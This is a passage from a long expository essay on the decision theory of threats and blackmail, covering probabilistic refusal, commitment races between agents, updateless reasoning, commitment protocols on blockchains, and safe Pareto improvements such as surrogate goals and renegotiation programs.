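This seems to me much better than the flat refusal that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend. It also fits the 2013 principle on average, since an unresponsive Baron gets slightly less than the 0 he would have had without threatening anyone.

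However, the Countess needs to know how much the Baron would lose by carrying out his threat. If he would lose only 50, he would profit from threatening someone who pays ten times in eleven, so she would have to pay less than five times in six to deter him. She would then lose 25 on average to an unresponsive Baron with these payoffs. If he would lose only 1, she could pay no more than about one time in eleven, which is close to refusing outright. Samin advises a target who knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs not to give in at all.

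The Baron must also be able to verify the probability without being able to predict the draw. Reading her code would show him that she pays at random. But computers often calculate "random" numbers from a starting value, and a Baron who has that value can work out in advance whether she will pay. He will then threaten her only when she is going to pay.

The Baron may also gain by repeating his demand, and a commenter on Samin's post noticed a similar problem in haggling. Suppose the Baron can ask again after a refusal, before he has to reveal anything, and the Countess makes a fresh draw each time. With two attempts, the chance that she refuses both is only 1/121, and threatening her earns him about 9.1 on average. She should therefore make one draw for each threatener and stick to the result. This is harder in haggling, because the other side may have an honest reason for returning with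 a better offer.

The reply works only against threats that would leave the threatener worse off if carried out. As another commenter observed, someone who treats "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house" as blackmail will fare badly. A lender who would rather have the house than an unpaid loan is issuing what Schelling would call a warning, and a policy of refusal doesn't discourage it. Nesov's *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* suggests that telling the two apart may be most of the difficulty.

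No one in this discussion has derived the probabilistic reply from a formal version of functional or updateless decision theory. When one commenter asked whether this was possible, another recalled Yudkowsky calling it an open problem. The calculation above shows only that the reply is the Countess's best policy when *r* is fixed and above 0.45, not that a Baron who reasons equally well would choose to be responsive.

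### Threats made to a crowd

So far, a responsive Baron has responded to the Countess in particular. In *Blackmail, continued*, Armstrong (2014) considers threats against a group whose members the threatener can't tell apart. His example is the American plea bargain. Prosecutors threaten defendants with a long list of charges to get them to plead guilty to a lesser one, and make an example of anyone who refuses. If every defendant were an updateless agent, they would all refuse and the practice would end. But most are not, so prosecutors keep making the threats, and an updateless agent who refuses gets the heavy sentence. Armstrong concludes that even a perfect updateless agent must sometimes give in.

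The Baron's payoffs show when this happens. Suppose that he threatens 1,000 people who will pay and 10 who will refuse. He collects 10,000 from the first group and loses 1,000 on the second. The refusers have each lost 100 instead of 10, and their refusal has protected nobody. The threats stay profitable until there are at least 100 refusers. Below that number, an updateless agent should pay, because a policy of paying has the better expected result. This is consistent with the theory, because the Baron is responsive to the group as a whole but hardly at all to any one member, so *r* is close to 0 from that member's point of view.

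Above that number, updateless agents can protect everyone, as long as each recognises that the others will reach the same decision. They may not have to refuse every time. If 500 of them are mixed in with the 1,000 payers, each can pay up to about 73 per cent of the time and still leave the Baron with no profit. The Countess could pay more often on her own, because her refusals would not have to offset what he collects from anyone else.

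Several commenters replied that updateless agents could avoid the problem by identifying themselves, since the threatener would then have no reason to threaten them. One difficulty raised in the discussion is that the people who pay must also know that the threatener can tell the two groups apart. Otherwise, when they see him spare a refuser, they may conclude that they can refuse too. Another commenter doubted that prosecutors would respond to such signals at all, and compared them to a short script that threatens everyone, goes easy on those who plead guilty and punishes the rest as severely as possible. Someone answered that prosecutors follow the script because it works, so they would presumably abandon it if enough defendants refused, though a small minority wouldn't be enough.

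Armstrong's argument is strongest when threateners know only how a population tends to behave. If the Baron can read the Countess's code, he can distinguish her from people who would pay. But his other targets may not know he has read it. If they would take his silence as a sign that refusing is safe, he has a reason to threaten her and carry out the threat, even though he knows she won't pay. Revealing her secret costs him 100, so he comes out ahead if it persuades more than ten other people to pay him.

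## Who commits before learning what

A policy of refusing threats protects the Countess only if the Baron works it out before he fixes his own policy. Both are programs with readable code, so either could commit first. On one view, the old paradox about threats takes this form when the parties are programs, and the outcome depends on which agent treats the other's commitment as a fact.

### Armstrong's two programs

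Armstrong's post on the Baron and the Countess includes code for both of them. Write S_B for the Baron's source code, S_C for the Countess's, and X for whatever she already knows. Slightly tidied, the programs are:

```
Baron(S_C):
    check from S_C that she takes his tactic as given
    for each of his four tactics t:
        run Countess(t, S_B) and note his payoff
    adopt the tactic with the highest payoff

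Countess(X, S_B):
    if X states his tactic, take it as given
    otherwise, run Baron(S_C) to find it, then take it as given
    for each reply, "pay" and "do not pay":
        note her payoff against that tactic
    give the reply with the highest payoff
```

Suppose the Countess starts out knowing nothing about his tactic. Her program runs his to find out. His program confirms that she will take his tactic as given, then runs hers four times, once for each tactic. In these inner runs, X already specifies a tactic, so her program doesn't need to run his again. It returns her best response to each tactic. Given these responses, only blackmail earns him more than 0, so he adopts it. The outer run of her program takes this as given and pays.

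The Baron's program works out how the Countess would respond to his tactics, but her program never works out which tactic he would adopt if she refused. Armstrong calls the Baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage", a term he credits to Yudkowsky. One agent has this vantage over another if it chooses by predicting the other's reply to each of its options, while the other takes the first agent's choice as given. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has it over the player. The Baron's vantage doesn't come from the payoffs, since he and the Countess would each lose 100 from revelation.

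Swapping the roles reverses the outcome. The Countess now compares sixteen rules, one for each way of assigning "pay" or "do not pay" to the Baron's four tactics. She tests each rule on a model of the Baron that takes the rule as given. If her rule is never to pay, blackmail would earn him −100, so he chooses a tactic that keeps him silent after a refusal. She gets 0, her highest possible payoff in this game.

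Someone else can also take the vantage on her behalf. Armstrong imagines her brother, the Archduke of Respectability, fixing a rule to shoot the Baron if the Baron adopts blackmail or blabbermouth. If the Baron takes this rule as given, he will leave her alone, even if he has the vantage over her.

If both programs try out their options on each other, neither finishes, because each keeps running the other. Armstrong first gave this endless loop as the reason two agents can't each have the vantage over the other, but he later noted that only certain naive programs get stuck this way. His revised, more general reason is that each agent would have to be right that the other takes its choice as given, when neither does.

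He also admits that the two programs are incomplete and may do badly against other agents. A Countess whose whole code is "do not pay" fails the Baron's opening check, and his code doesn't specify what happens next. If the Baron compared his tactics anyway, he would find that threatening her loses him 100, and he would keep quiet. The example therefore shows only that a Countess built in a particular way can be blackmailed, which is all that a reply under the post claims.

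A commenter in another discussion pointed out that an abstract argument can't favour either side. If it proved that committing always protects a target, swapping the names would prove that committing always protects a threatener.

### Order without a clock

The Countess acts before the Baron, yet he leads in Armstrong's code, because his tactic is already fixed when she chooses. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* calls this kind of order "strategic time". One decision comes before another if the second can depend on the first, whatever the clock says. Two decisions can be related in four ways:

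| Who can condition on whom | Baron and Countess |
|---|---|
| Neither on the other | Both may commit blindly and end at (−100, −100) |
| She on his tactic | She pays, he stays silent (10, −10) |
| He on her rule | She refuses, he stays silent (0, 0) |
| Each on the other | The outcome depends on how the programs resolve the loop |

A refusal that the Countess wrote down last year and locked in a drawer has no strategic priority over a threat the Baron makes today without knowing about the refusal. However, a program that has never run can still have strategic priority if others work out from its code what it will do.

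Programs that search for proofs can sometimes resolve the fourth case, as two FairBots do when each proves that the other will cooperate. The post describes this as finding a stable loop, in which each output is consistent with the prediction that produced it. Some loops have no stable solution. A program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent cooperates can't prove this about a copy of itself, because a proof would make both copies defect.

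When there are several stable loops, the program's predictions help determine which one occurs. The post therefore suggests giving the part that makes predictions a ranked list of outputs to try to prove. This is sensible when both owners want the same loop. But the Baron would rank payment first and the Countess would rank refusal first, so their conflict would reappear in the rankings.

### The race to commit

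If leading is an advantage, each agent has a reason to commit early. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this can end badly for everyone. His argument concerns "consequentialists", by which he means agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care whether someone's past malice created their present options. It runs roughly as follows:

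1. Such agents are "bullies". They threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating.
2. They are also "cowards". They give in to credible threats unless they have enough to lose in reputation.
3. An agent that commits first can therefore control one that learns of the commitment before making its own.
4. Each agent thus wants to commit before it learns what others have committed to. Thinking for longer is dangerous, because it may reveal a commitment to which the agent would then submit.
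5. Agents that commit this early know little about each other, so their commitments may be incompatible.

"First" here refers to the order in which agents learn things, as in strategic time. Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let a shared pot grow. They do better together if both wait, but each does better by stopping just before the other would.

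The Baron and the Countess can get into such a race without either miscalculating. Suppose each believes that waiting would let the other go first, and that there is a 5 per cent chance the other has already committed unseen. The Baron can expect an average of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 from committing to blackmail and 0 from waiting. The Countess can expect −5 from committing to refuse and −10 from waiting, so both commit and each gets −100.

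The Baron and the Countess might have avoided this if each had noticed that the other faces a similar calculation. But if the Countess concludes that the Baron has probably committed already, her best response is to pay, so he wants her to reach that conclusion. This gives her a reason to stop reasoning before she reaches it.

Agents can also clash when neither intends to extort the other. In Kokotajlo's example, two artificial general intelligences (AI systems with broad, human-like abilities) each commit to heavily punishing anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

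Both solutions are respectable ways to divide the gains from an agreement. Nash's maximises the product of the two parties' gains, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose two agents can choose between a project worth 5 to the first and 10 to the second, and another worth 10 to the first and nothing to the second. They may draw lots between the projects, and they get nothing if they disagree. Nash's solution chooses the first project, which gives them 5 and 10. Kalai and Smorodinsky's chooses the first project with probability ⅔ and the second otherwise, which gives each agent 6⅔ on average. If each agent insists on the solution that favours it, their demands can't both be met, and each thinks the other is bullying it.

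Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents could make bad commitments, because the pressure to commit early acts on them before they are wise enough to foresee this and choose better ones. To the objection that damaging fights are rare among people, he replies that people can't bind themselves by editing their own code, and that such fights do happen under anarchy. A third objection is that an agent persuaded to commit early would also fall for many other arguments for acting before it is too late, and would therefore be too foolish to be dangerous. He hopes this is right but wouldn't count on it. He is also unsure whether commitment races are a serious problem. He recalls resolving to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and is glad that he couldn't actually bind himself.

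### Is there a general solution?

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, doubts that anyone knows how to avoid these races in general. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress. Yudkowsky had described how he would act in one particular game, but Dai could not see how to turn that reasoning into a decision theory, even informally. Dai thought it plausible that there is no elegant solution and that agents would simply race as cleverly as they could, perhaps with some trading. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to solve, and said he had only been describing properties a solution would need.

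Kokotajlo suggested looking beyond standard decision theories. An agent could be constrained to refuse anything it recognised as exploitation, even when giving in looked better. If enough agents were like this, making threats would be a poor strategy and there would be less reason to race to commit. A critic replied that would-be exploiters could reason in the same way and might adopt a constraint against compromising, for fear that willingness to compromise would weaken their bargaining position.

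Kokotajlo answered that exploitation requires the exploiter to gain, so no one can use threats to exploit an agent that never gives in, though others may still hurt it. For example, an unresponsive Baron can hurt a Countess who always refuses without exploiting her.

### Does an updateless agent need to avoid information?

Updateless agents might seem immune to the race, since learning of a threat doesn't make them abandon their policy. In a 2024 exchange, Yudkowsky disputed the idea that such agents fear information. He argued that learning, for them, means responding to new information as their earlier selves would have wanted, so information can hurt them only if some perverse agent accepts a loss to punish them for having it.

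Martín Soto, who had worked on updateless reasoning with Demski, agreed that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes. But it still has to decide which of its actions should depend on what it learns. More dependence lets it respond better to other agents, but also gives them more power over it. In his view, no rule can make this trade-off well for every set of initial beliefs, or *prior*. Agents with different priors may therefore choose policies that clash.

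The 5 per cent estimates in the race above could also be the priors of two updateless agents. The Baron's best policy is to threaten the Countess and carry out the threat if she refuses, while her best policy is to refuse. When they meet, each learns the other's policy but keeps to their own, because the policy that looked best beforehand included ignoring this information. The Baron adopted his policy because he expected it to benefit him, although he loses 100 by revealing the affair and so may look like one of Yudkowsky's perverse agents.

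Reasoning creates a similar problem even when an agent observes nothing new. Soto illustrates this with a version of counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin toss with whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even. An agent that works out the digit before choosing its policy may no longer want to pay in the losing case, and then misses the larger reward in the winning case. But an agent that never works anything out will make poor decisions elsewhere. In a commitment race, even a rough idea of how the opponent probably reasons can count as learning about its move. Demski describes two updateless agents in a room as racing to make the least informed decision.

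In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. One commenter proposed that an agent playing this game should be free to learn anything about its opponent, but shouldn't always choose the response that is best at that moment. If the agent learns that the other driver will never swerve, it should still drive straight often enough to make that commitment unprofitable, as the Countess can refuse just often enough to deter the Baron. Soto replied that the opponent might be equally ready to punish the agent's idea of fairness, and that whether the plan works again depends on what each expects of the other.

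Open-minded updatelessness, a 2023 proposal, addresses part of this problem. When an agent discovers a possibility it had never considered, rather than one it had thought unlikely, it revises its original prior to include that possibility and reconsiders its policy from there. If the Baron had never imagined that anyone might refuse on principle, he could change his policy on learning that such people exist, but if he had already given them a probability of 5 per cent, he would keep his policy after meeting one.

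Soto thinks this makes some partial commitments safer but doesn't remove the trade-off, because whether an agent should revise at all also depends on its beliefs about other agents. A defender of the proposal replied that an agent that knows of a specific reason not to revise can take it into account, and that without such a reason it would be arbitrary to assume that revising is harmful. The reply seems reasonable as advice to a single agent, but it doesn't give two agents the same prior.

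### Committing before looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, denies that advanced agents need to hurry to commit. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) An agent loses its chance to commit freely only when it reads its opponent's commitment, or when it has used so much computing power that its opponent can no longer simulate it. Until then, it can refrain from simulating its opponent and think about its own commitment for as long as it likes.

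Two agents that do this may still make incompatible commitments, so the post proposes a way to limit the damage. Suppose they are dividing a pie and each claims 51 per cent without seeing the other's claim. Each commits to destroying anything the other takes above 49 per cent. It also destroys a further half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. If *x* is the share each ends up with, then

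*x* = 49 − ½(51 − *x*),

so *x* is 47. Claims that overlap by two points therefore waste 6 per cent of the pie. Larger errors cost much more. If both claimed 60 per cent and used the same kind of rule, each would end up with only 20.

The extra punishment is meant to deter greedy claims. If each agent destroyed only what the other took above 49 per cent, an agent could safely claim 70 per cent. It would get the full 70 from an opponent that asked for only 30, and would otherwise still keep 49.

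This is a plausible way to divide a pie, because the parties can divide it however they like and an equal split is an obvious guess. It is harder to apply to blackmail, because the Baron can't reveal 2 per cent of the affair (although he could reveal it with a small probability), and he and the Countess have no obvious midpoint to converge on.

Within days, the post's author also found what he called a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument. An agent could turn itself into a rock with an ultimatum, meaning that it can no longer respond to anything. A careful agent might make an exception and give in to such rocks, but only if they became rocks without knowing about the exception. The exception seems harmless because it can't encourage anyone who knows about it to become a rock. But it rewards agents for committing before they understand the situation, so the race to commit may return. One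 reply was that refusing a rock's ultimatum punishes the earlier decision to become a rock, even though the refusal no longer matters to the rock. The author thought this might work, but only if a simple agent could somehow anticipate the refusal. He also worried that an agent might imagine its opponent accurately by accident. He still thought the pie rule could stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

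### Making the order public

Two other proposals allow one party to lead and are meant to ensure that the parties agree on which one it is. A protocol called Boomerang uses a public register to record when each commitment was made. Every commitment remains tentative for a fixed period. Before the period ends, the party that made the commitment submits a final decision to keep or revoke it, scrambled so that nobody can read it but everyone can check it later. The later party may make its decision depend on the earlier party's, but the earlier party can't normally do the reverse.

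Suppose the Baron registers his threat one second before the Countess registers her refusal, with a delay of one minute. He decides to keep his threat. She can decide to revoke her refusal if he keeps it, in which case she pays and they end at (10, −10). If she had registered first, he could have revoked his threat in the same way, and they would have ended at (0, 0). Either result is much better than (−100, −100), but under this protocol the order of commitment again depends on the clock, and a difference of one second determines who wins.

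The delay also gives the parties time to find a better deal. The proposal's example is a game of Chicken in which the driver who swerves loses 20 and the other gains 10. The later driver can offer a deal in which both stop and he admits defeat and pays the winner 1 unit. He then loses only 1, while the winner gets 11. The earlier driver can make her decision conditional on this offer, so she needn't give up her position before she knows he will honour it. The Baron and the Countess have no such deal, since every outcome better for her than paying for his silence is worse for him.

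Boomerang works only if the parties can't make equally credible commitments outside it. The proposal already includes a warning that a party could announce its decision and have a trusted proxy submit it. Programs can bypass the rules even more simply, because if the Countess can read in the Baron's source code that he will never revoke a threat, his threat is effectively final even during the tentative period. She can also keep refusing even though she committed second, perhaps to gain a reputation for ruthlessness, and the protocol doesn't prevent the resulting clash.

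Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, that run automatically once someone deploys them. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, represent a game as a tree of possible moves and treat a contract as a cut that removes some of its owner's later moves. The players choose their contracts in a fixed order before the game begins, and backward induction then gives the outcome. The first contract can specify a different cut for each contract the second player might deploy.

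Applied to the Baron and the Countess, their method gives a different outcome for each order:

- **His contract first:** He removes silence after a refusal, whatever contract she deploys, so she pays. The outcome is (10, −10).
- **Her contract first:** She removes the option of paying, whatever contract he deploys, so he stays silent. The outcome is (0, 0).

These are the two outcomes of Armstrong's programs, but here the ledger determines who has the vantage. The second player always sees the first contract, which rules out both an endless loop and a clash between players who committed without seeing each other's contracts. Going first is never a disadvantage in this model, since a player can deploy an empty contract. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give a fast method for finding the best contract when there are two contracts and players can see all earlier moves, but prove that the general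 problem becomes intractable as the number of contracts grows.

Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, show how a player who commits first can make a deterrent provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. British prime ministers write secret letters telling submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Suppose an enemy can read the letters and has already committed to attack if they contain an order to retaliate. The prime minister must then either bring on the attack by ordering retaliation or leave Britain exposed by forbidding it.

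A game is "Stackelberg resilient" if letting the players make such commitments, in any order, leaves its equilibrium payoffs unchanged. The name comes from Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm commits before another. The Baron's game is not resilient, because the outcome changes when he commits first. It would be resilient if revelation cost the Countess less than the 10 he demands. If the ledger chose the order by a fair coin toss, he would gain 5 on average and she would lose 5, compared with a game in which nobody could commit. Neither would then gain by hurrying to commit.

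Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the game. Landis and Schwartzbach compare two escrow schemes, which hold a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. Under one, a seller who commits first can force the buyer to dispute the delivery of goods that did arrive and so lose a deposit. The other serves the same purpose, but its outcome doesn't depend on the order of commitments.

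## Making failed threats less costly

Neither public registers nor updateless reasoning can guarantee that commitments will be compatible. Some researchers therefore accept that commitments will sometimes clash, and look for agreements that would make these clashes less damaging.

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April 2026 by the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, proposes leaving both sides' demands as they are and changing what happens when neither gives way. Agents could instead let each commitment lapse when it meets an incompatible one, but DiGiovanni explains why they might reject this. If the Baron knows that the Countess will drop her refusal when it meets a threat, he has a strong reason to threaten her. She may therefore keep her refusal unconditional, and he can reason the same way about his threat.

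Suppose two countries are about to fight over a territory. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, suggest that the countries could instead hold a lottery in which each one's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Both would avoid the losses from fighting, and neither would be less likely to get the territory.

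### Improving every possible outcome

One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it makes someone better off and no one worse off. Before the parties can agree on such an improvement, they usually have to agree on what would happen without it. Suppose the Baron is sure the Countess would pay, so he expects 10, while she is sure he would never dare to threaten her, so she expects 0. No outcome of their game gives him at least 10 and her at least 0, so at least one of them will reject any deal.

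In 2022, Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer proposed improving on every outcome that might have occurred, so that the parties needn't agree on which one it would have been. They called such a change a safe Pareto improvement. In their model, each player sends a representative to play the game, without knowing how the representatives will play. Write Π(*G*) for the outcome that the representatives would reach in a game *G*. As Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, set out the definition, a game *G*′ is a safe Pareto improvement on *G* if

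*u*ᵢ(Π(*G*′)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(Π(*G*))

for every player *i* and every possible Π, and someone does strictly better in at least one case. Here *u* measures what the players themselves care about, even if they have told their representatives to pursue something else.

If the representatives might do anything, hardly any change would qualify, so Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions. The first is that representatives ignore any strictly dominated action, meaning one that does worse than some other action whatever the other side does. The second is that they play isomorphic games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if their actions can be matched one to one so that each player's payoffs in one game are a positive multiple of their payoffs in the other, plus a constant.

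### Surrogate goals

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld first proposed a version of the idea in unpublished work in 2016, before the definition existed. Baumann (2017) named that version "surrogate goals" in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. Baumann imagines that Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can extort money by threatening to kill her. She changes her own goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses to pay and he carries out that threat, he makes a useless sphere and Alice stays alive.

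The Countess could do the same with a vase that belongs to the Baron. Suppose the vase is worth 99 to him, and she comes to care as much about keeping it intact as about avoiding scandal. He would lose 99 by smashing it and 100 by revealing the affair, so he threatens to smash it. She pays as often as before. If their commitments clash, he loses 99 and she loses nothing she originally cared about, so the outcome is (−99, 0) instead of (−100, −100).

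Baumann argues that a surrogate goal should be "threatener-neutral", making threats neither more nor less attractive. With a vase worth 99, the Baron profits from a threat if the Countess refuses less than about 9.2 per cent of the time, compared with 9.1 per cent without the surrogate. If she refuses one time in five, threatening to reveal the affair would lose him 12 on average, so he would leave her alone. But if the vase were worthless, threatening it would earn him 8 on average, and she would lose 8. If the vase were worth 150, he would go back to threatening to reveal the affair, and the surrogate would not protect her.

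She may not know what the vase is worth to him. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) points out that this uncertainty makes it hard to deflect threats while keeping the surrogate threatener-neutral. To be sure that every possible Baron switches to the vase, she would have to choose one that is worth little enough even to the Baron who values it most. The other Barons would then have too little to lose by making threats.

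The new goal also has to be credible and lasting. If the Baron thinks she is pretending, he will threaten the original target. And once she sincerely cares about the vase, she has a reason to protect it by adopting yet another surrogate, or to stop caring about it. Baumann suggests that an updateless agent could avoid this problem by following a policy of treating threats to the vase as seriously as threats to its reputation, without changing its goals. DiGiovanni similarly requires only that the target be as likely to give in to the substitute threat as to an equally credible real one that would be slightly worse for the threatener. A program could implement this with a few extra lines of code.

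### How two programs miss each other

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the players have no probabilities for what their representatives will do. DiGiovanni and colleagues instead give the players probabilities and let them submit programs that maximise their expected payoffs. Their example is the Scheduling Game, in which two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their owners. The owners meet only if both assistants choose the same slot:

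| What the assistants choose | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 may have submitted this accommodating program:

*If the other program is "always Slot 1", choose Slot 1. Otherwise, choose Slot 2.*

If player 2 submits this with probability *c* and "always Slot 2" otherwise, player 1 gets 3*c* on average by submitting "always Slot 1". With any other program, player 1 would get at most 1, because both of player 2's possible programs would choose Slot 2. "Always Slot 1" is therefore player 1's best choice if *c* is above one third. Player 2 may reason the same way about player 1 and submit "always Slot 2". The assistants then choose different slots, so nobody meets.

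This is a subjective equilibrium, meaning each program is the best choice given its owner's beliefs, which may be wrong. It isn't a program equilibrium, since either player would have gained by giving way. A clash between the Baron's blackmail program and the Countess's refusal is also a subjective equilibrium if each player is confident enough that the other will back down.

### A program that renegotiates

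To reduce the cost of such failures, DiGiovanni and colleagues wrap each player's original program, or default, in a second program. Each wrapper contains a renegotiation function, a rule that proposes an outcome at least as good for both players as whatever the defaults would have produced. In simplified form, it is:

```
Renegotiator(other):
1   if other is also a renegotiation program:
2       find the outcome d of my default against its default
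3       if we both propose the same replacement for d:
4           play my part of the replacement
5       else:
6           play my part of d
7   else:
8       play what my default would play against other
```

Suppose the defaults are "always Slot 1" and "always Slot 2", and both players propose Slot 3 whenever the defaults disagree. On line 1, each program recognises the other wrapper from its code. On line 2, it computes that the defaults would choose Slots 1 and 2, for payoffs of (0, 0). This doesn't start an endless loop, because the defaults aren't renegotiation programs. The proposals match on line 3, so both programs choose Slot 3 on line 4, and each owner gets 1.

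If player 2 had proposed Slot 2 instead, the proposals wouldn't match, and line 6 would leave the players with the original failure. If player 2 had submitted a plain "always Slot 2" program, player 1's program would skip to line 8 and choose Slot 1. Player 1 would get 0 in both cases, as she would have without the wrapper.

A player can lose by wrapping its default program in a renegotiation program if the other program treats the wrapper worse than the default inside it. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume that players are certain that "renegotiation won't be punished". Under this assumption, if two programs fail to renegotiate, each responds to the other as it would have responded to the other's default. If players also prefer to renegotiate when it makes no difference to their expected payoff, each will always choose some renegotiation program.

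The accommodating program above, read literally, breaks this assumption because it gives way only to the exact text "always Slot 1". If player 1 puts that text inside a wrapper, the program no longer matches it and chooses Slot 2, so player 1 gets 0 instead of 3. To satisfy the assumption, the program would have to look inside the wrapper and give way to the default it finds there.

### Agreeing on which improvement to make

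The players still have to propose the same replacement. Player 1 would like to replace every failure with Slot 1, while player 2 would prefer Slot 2, so the original disagreement can return as a disagreement about what to propose. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of this problem by letting each program offer a set of acceptable outcomes. If the sets overlap, a shared rule selects an outcome from the overlap that can't be improved for one player without making it worse for the other. The players need to use the same rule, but they have no reason to bargain over which one, because they could get the same results under a different rule by changing their offers.

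An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is a Pareto improvement on it. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are Slot 1, Slot 2 and lotteries between them. The least that either player gets in any of these is 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that each player is willing to accept at least this lowest efficient payoff.

To see why, suppose that the programs are about to fail and leave both players with 0. Player 1 can offer every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and herself anything from 1 to 3. This can't hurt her unless player 2 responds by withdrawing other outcomes. He has no obvious reason to do so, because the offer doesn't reward him for holding out. He could have got the same 1 by giving in completely and accepting Slot 1. Player 2 can make the corresponding offer, which gives player 1 exactly 1 and himself anything from 1 to 3. The two sets overlap at (1, 1), so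 both players can get at least 1.

If player 1 also offered a lottery worth 2 to each, a player 2 who would have accepted Slot 1 might stop accepting it and hold out for the lottery. Even offering (1, 1) to everyone can leave player 1 worse off. Against some opponents, she might have reached an outcome worth 2 to her and 0.8 to them, and the selection rule might now choose (1, 1) instead. Her offers therefore have to depend on the other program, and she adds only outcomes that leave both players at least as well off as they would have been without the additions.

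This argument can't guarantee them anything more. Suppose the programs renegotiate over many rounds and must make some improvement in each. Player 1 may expect player 2 to eventually concede almost everything, so she offers him only a tiny improvement each round. If player 2 expects the same of her, both may end up with payoffs barely above 1, although an equal lottery between Slots 1 and 2 would have given them 2 each. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that such beliefs can keep both players as close as we like to their lowest efficient payoffs in any bargaining problem that meets mild conditions.

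### Bargaining harder because conflict is cheap

In the Baron's game, the efficient outcomes are those in which he never reveals the affair. His lowest payoff among these is 0 and the Countess's is −10. They can achieve (0, −10) if she pays half the time and he reveals one time in twenty. Renegotiation can therefore replace a clash worth (−100, −100) with an outcome that leaves him no worse off than if he had never threatened her, and her no worse off than if she had paid.

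Unfortunately, this also removes the Baron's risk in making a threat. If the Countess refuses with probability *r*, he now gets 10(1 − *r*) from threatening her, which is never below 0. A reliable refusal used to deter him because he would lose 100 if his threat failed. Now he loses nothing by trying, and she may lose 10 where she would have lost nothing. The new clash is better than the old one, but deterrence might have prevented the old one altogether.

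DiGiovanni acknowledges a version of this problem. The program that supports the guarantee offers its fallback to any program of the right type, so the other side has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. It seems easy to restrict the offer to programs that don't bargain harder against those who make it, although DiGiovanni says the formal details still need checking.

It is less clear what "harder" should mean. DiGiovanni distinguishes two standards:

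- **Participation independence:** an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if the other side had not taken part in the improvement.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part.

Suppose the Baron faces many targets, each of whom refuses half the time. If he loses 100 when a threat fails, he loses 45 per threat on average, so he threatens no one. If a share *s* of the targets will renegotiate failed threats to (0, −10), he gains 5 on average from threatening each of these and loses 45 on average from threatening each of the others. He therefore gains by threatening everyone if *s* is above 90 per cent. He treats all his targets alike, which satisfies participation independence. But he would not have threatened any target he knew would refuse to renegotiate, so he violates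 foreknowledge independence.

Under this policy, a target who renegotiates loses 10 on average, and one who doesn't loses 55. Each target is right to renegotiate, but none would have lost anything if renegotiation had been impossible. DiGiovanni thinks the argument for foreknowledge independence is still unclear and leaves open whether agents need it. This example suggests that targets as a group do. Foreknowledge independence is also harder to verify, because the Countess can read in the Baron's code how he would treat someone who doesn't renegotiate, but the code may not show why he chose to treat them that way.

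Vojta Kovarik, who studies game theory, formalised a similar objection in 2021. He imagines bandits who normally carry weapons when they rob caravans. A caravan gets a payoff of 3 if it gives in and −2 if it resists. The merchants promise to respond to an unarmed demand as they would to an armed one, so the bandits can leave their weapons at home. But against unarmed bandits, a caravan gets 4 by giving in and 9 by resisting. Once more than half the bandits come unarmed, merchants do better by telling their caravans to resist every demand. Even if no merchant intends this, those whose caravans resist will prosper and the others will copy them.

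A commenter replied that the merchants should make a stronger promise, to respond as they would have in a world where all demands were armed. The commenter added that the bandits should leave their weapons at home only for merchants who promise this. Kovarik agreed that this would work but didn't see how people could make such a promise, since that world might have had a very different history. He thought it more realistic for advanced AI systems.

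Oesterheld thought the idea could be practical in isolated cases. Two parties could send lawyers to a negotiation and agree by contract to pay them according to how well they do in the modified game. A client might beg the lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer's pay would give them a reason to ignore this. The clients could still choose more aggressive lawyers because they know that failure would now do less harm, although Oesterheld doubted that choosing such lawyers would be easy in practice.

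The order of decisions matters for surrogate goals too. If the Countess cares about the vase before she decides when to refuse, she will take threats against it seriously. If she first plans to adopt the surrogate and then writes her refusal policy, she knows that a failed threat will only break a vase, and she may decide to refuse every time. The Baron then has no reason to accept the substitute. DiGiovanni therefore suggests that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

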